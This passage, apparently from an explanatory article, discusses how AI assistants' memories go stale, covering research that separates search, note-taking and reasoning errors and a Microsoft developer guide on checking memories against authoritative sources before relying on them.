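- Revision aging occurs when a fact changes and the agent gives the old version.
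- Maintenance aging follows work on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that writes its notes. They compare each such run with an identical one in which nobody made the change.

Only revision aging involves stale information, so an assistant can deteriorate even if nothing in the user's life changes. The fictional country in Grush's story looks more like a case of interference. The agents had particular trouble with questions that depend on a series of updates, such as what a budget used to be or how often it had changed. Their accuracy on these questions collapsed as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its context.

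Replacing the model that maintained a memory made some systems lose facts they had kept, but it had almost no effect on systems that search stored records or let the agent manage its own store. Deployed assistants go through similar changes. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's new memory, it let them export the old version until 9 September 2026, in case Claude seemed to have forgotten something.

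To find out where an error arises, Zhu and colleagues compare three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. A perfect search supplies the relevant notes from the agent's own memory, together with any competing values.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations instead of its notes.

Suppose an assistant answers 50% of questions correctly in the first condition, 65% in the second and 90% in the third. Better search could add up to 15 percentage points, and better notes another 25. The last 10 points would depend on how the model uses the evidence. A stronger model improves only the steps it carries out, so replacing the model that answers questions won't restore a detail already missing from the notes.

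The simulations make these causes easier to separate, but the researchers chose how many facts to add and how often to change them. The curves therefore can't predict how quickly a particular person's assistant would deteriorate.

### Checking a memory before relying on it

An assistant that updates its memory during chats still keeps the wrong date if a deadline moves and the user never mentions it.

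Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (2026), a guide for developers, proposes a design for such cases. In its example, an engineering manager likes summaries in the order "impact, owner, next action" and mentions that the Atlas project is due on 15 December. The company's project database later moves the date to 18 November. An agent that had saved the December date would format its summary correctly but give the old date, which could make the team miss its deadline.

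Microsoft's principle is that memory is "useful context, not automatic authority." In this design, the agent remembers how the manager likes summaries, because the manager is the authority on that. It looks up the date in the database whenever it needs a current answer, and the system removes the outdated copy.

The guide also divides each operation between the agent and the software around it:

- To remember something, the agent proposes a fact, and a separate policy layer decides whether to store it and for how long.
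- To retrieve a memory, the agent states what it needs, and the system searches only the records it is authorized to use.
- To revalidate a memory, the system checks its age or version and asks the authoritative source for the current value. If the source is unavailable, the agent may show the saved value only where the policy allows it, with its source and date.
- To forget a memory, the system deletes it along with any summaries or search entries made from it, then verifies that they are gone. If the deletion fails, it tries again and eventually alerts someone.

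Microsoft presents this as a proposed system design, not as an experimental result. It addresses a weakness seen in the tests of changed tools and withdrawn bans, where agents seldom rechecked information they already had. The policy layer can control when the agent checks, so a developer could require a fresh lookup for every project date, even if the agent wouldn't have done one on its own.

Revalidation also needs a source that is more reliable than the memory. A project database can supply a deadline, and an online calendar can supply a meeting time. No database records whether someone still cycles to work or has stopped eating dairy, so for many personal memories the assistant can only ask the user. Microsoft's division of tasks doesn't specify how often the assistant should ask.
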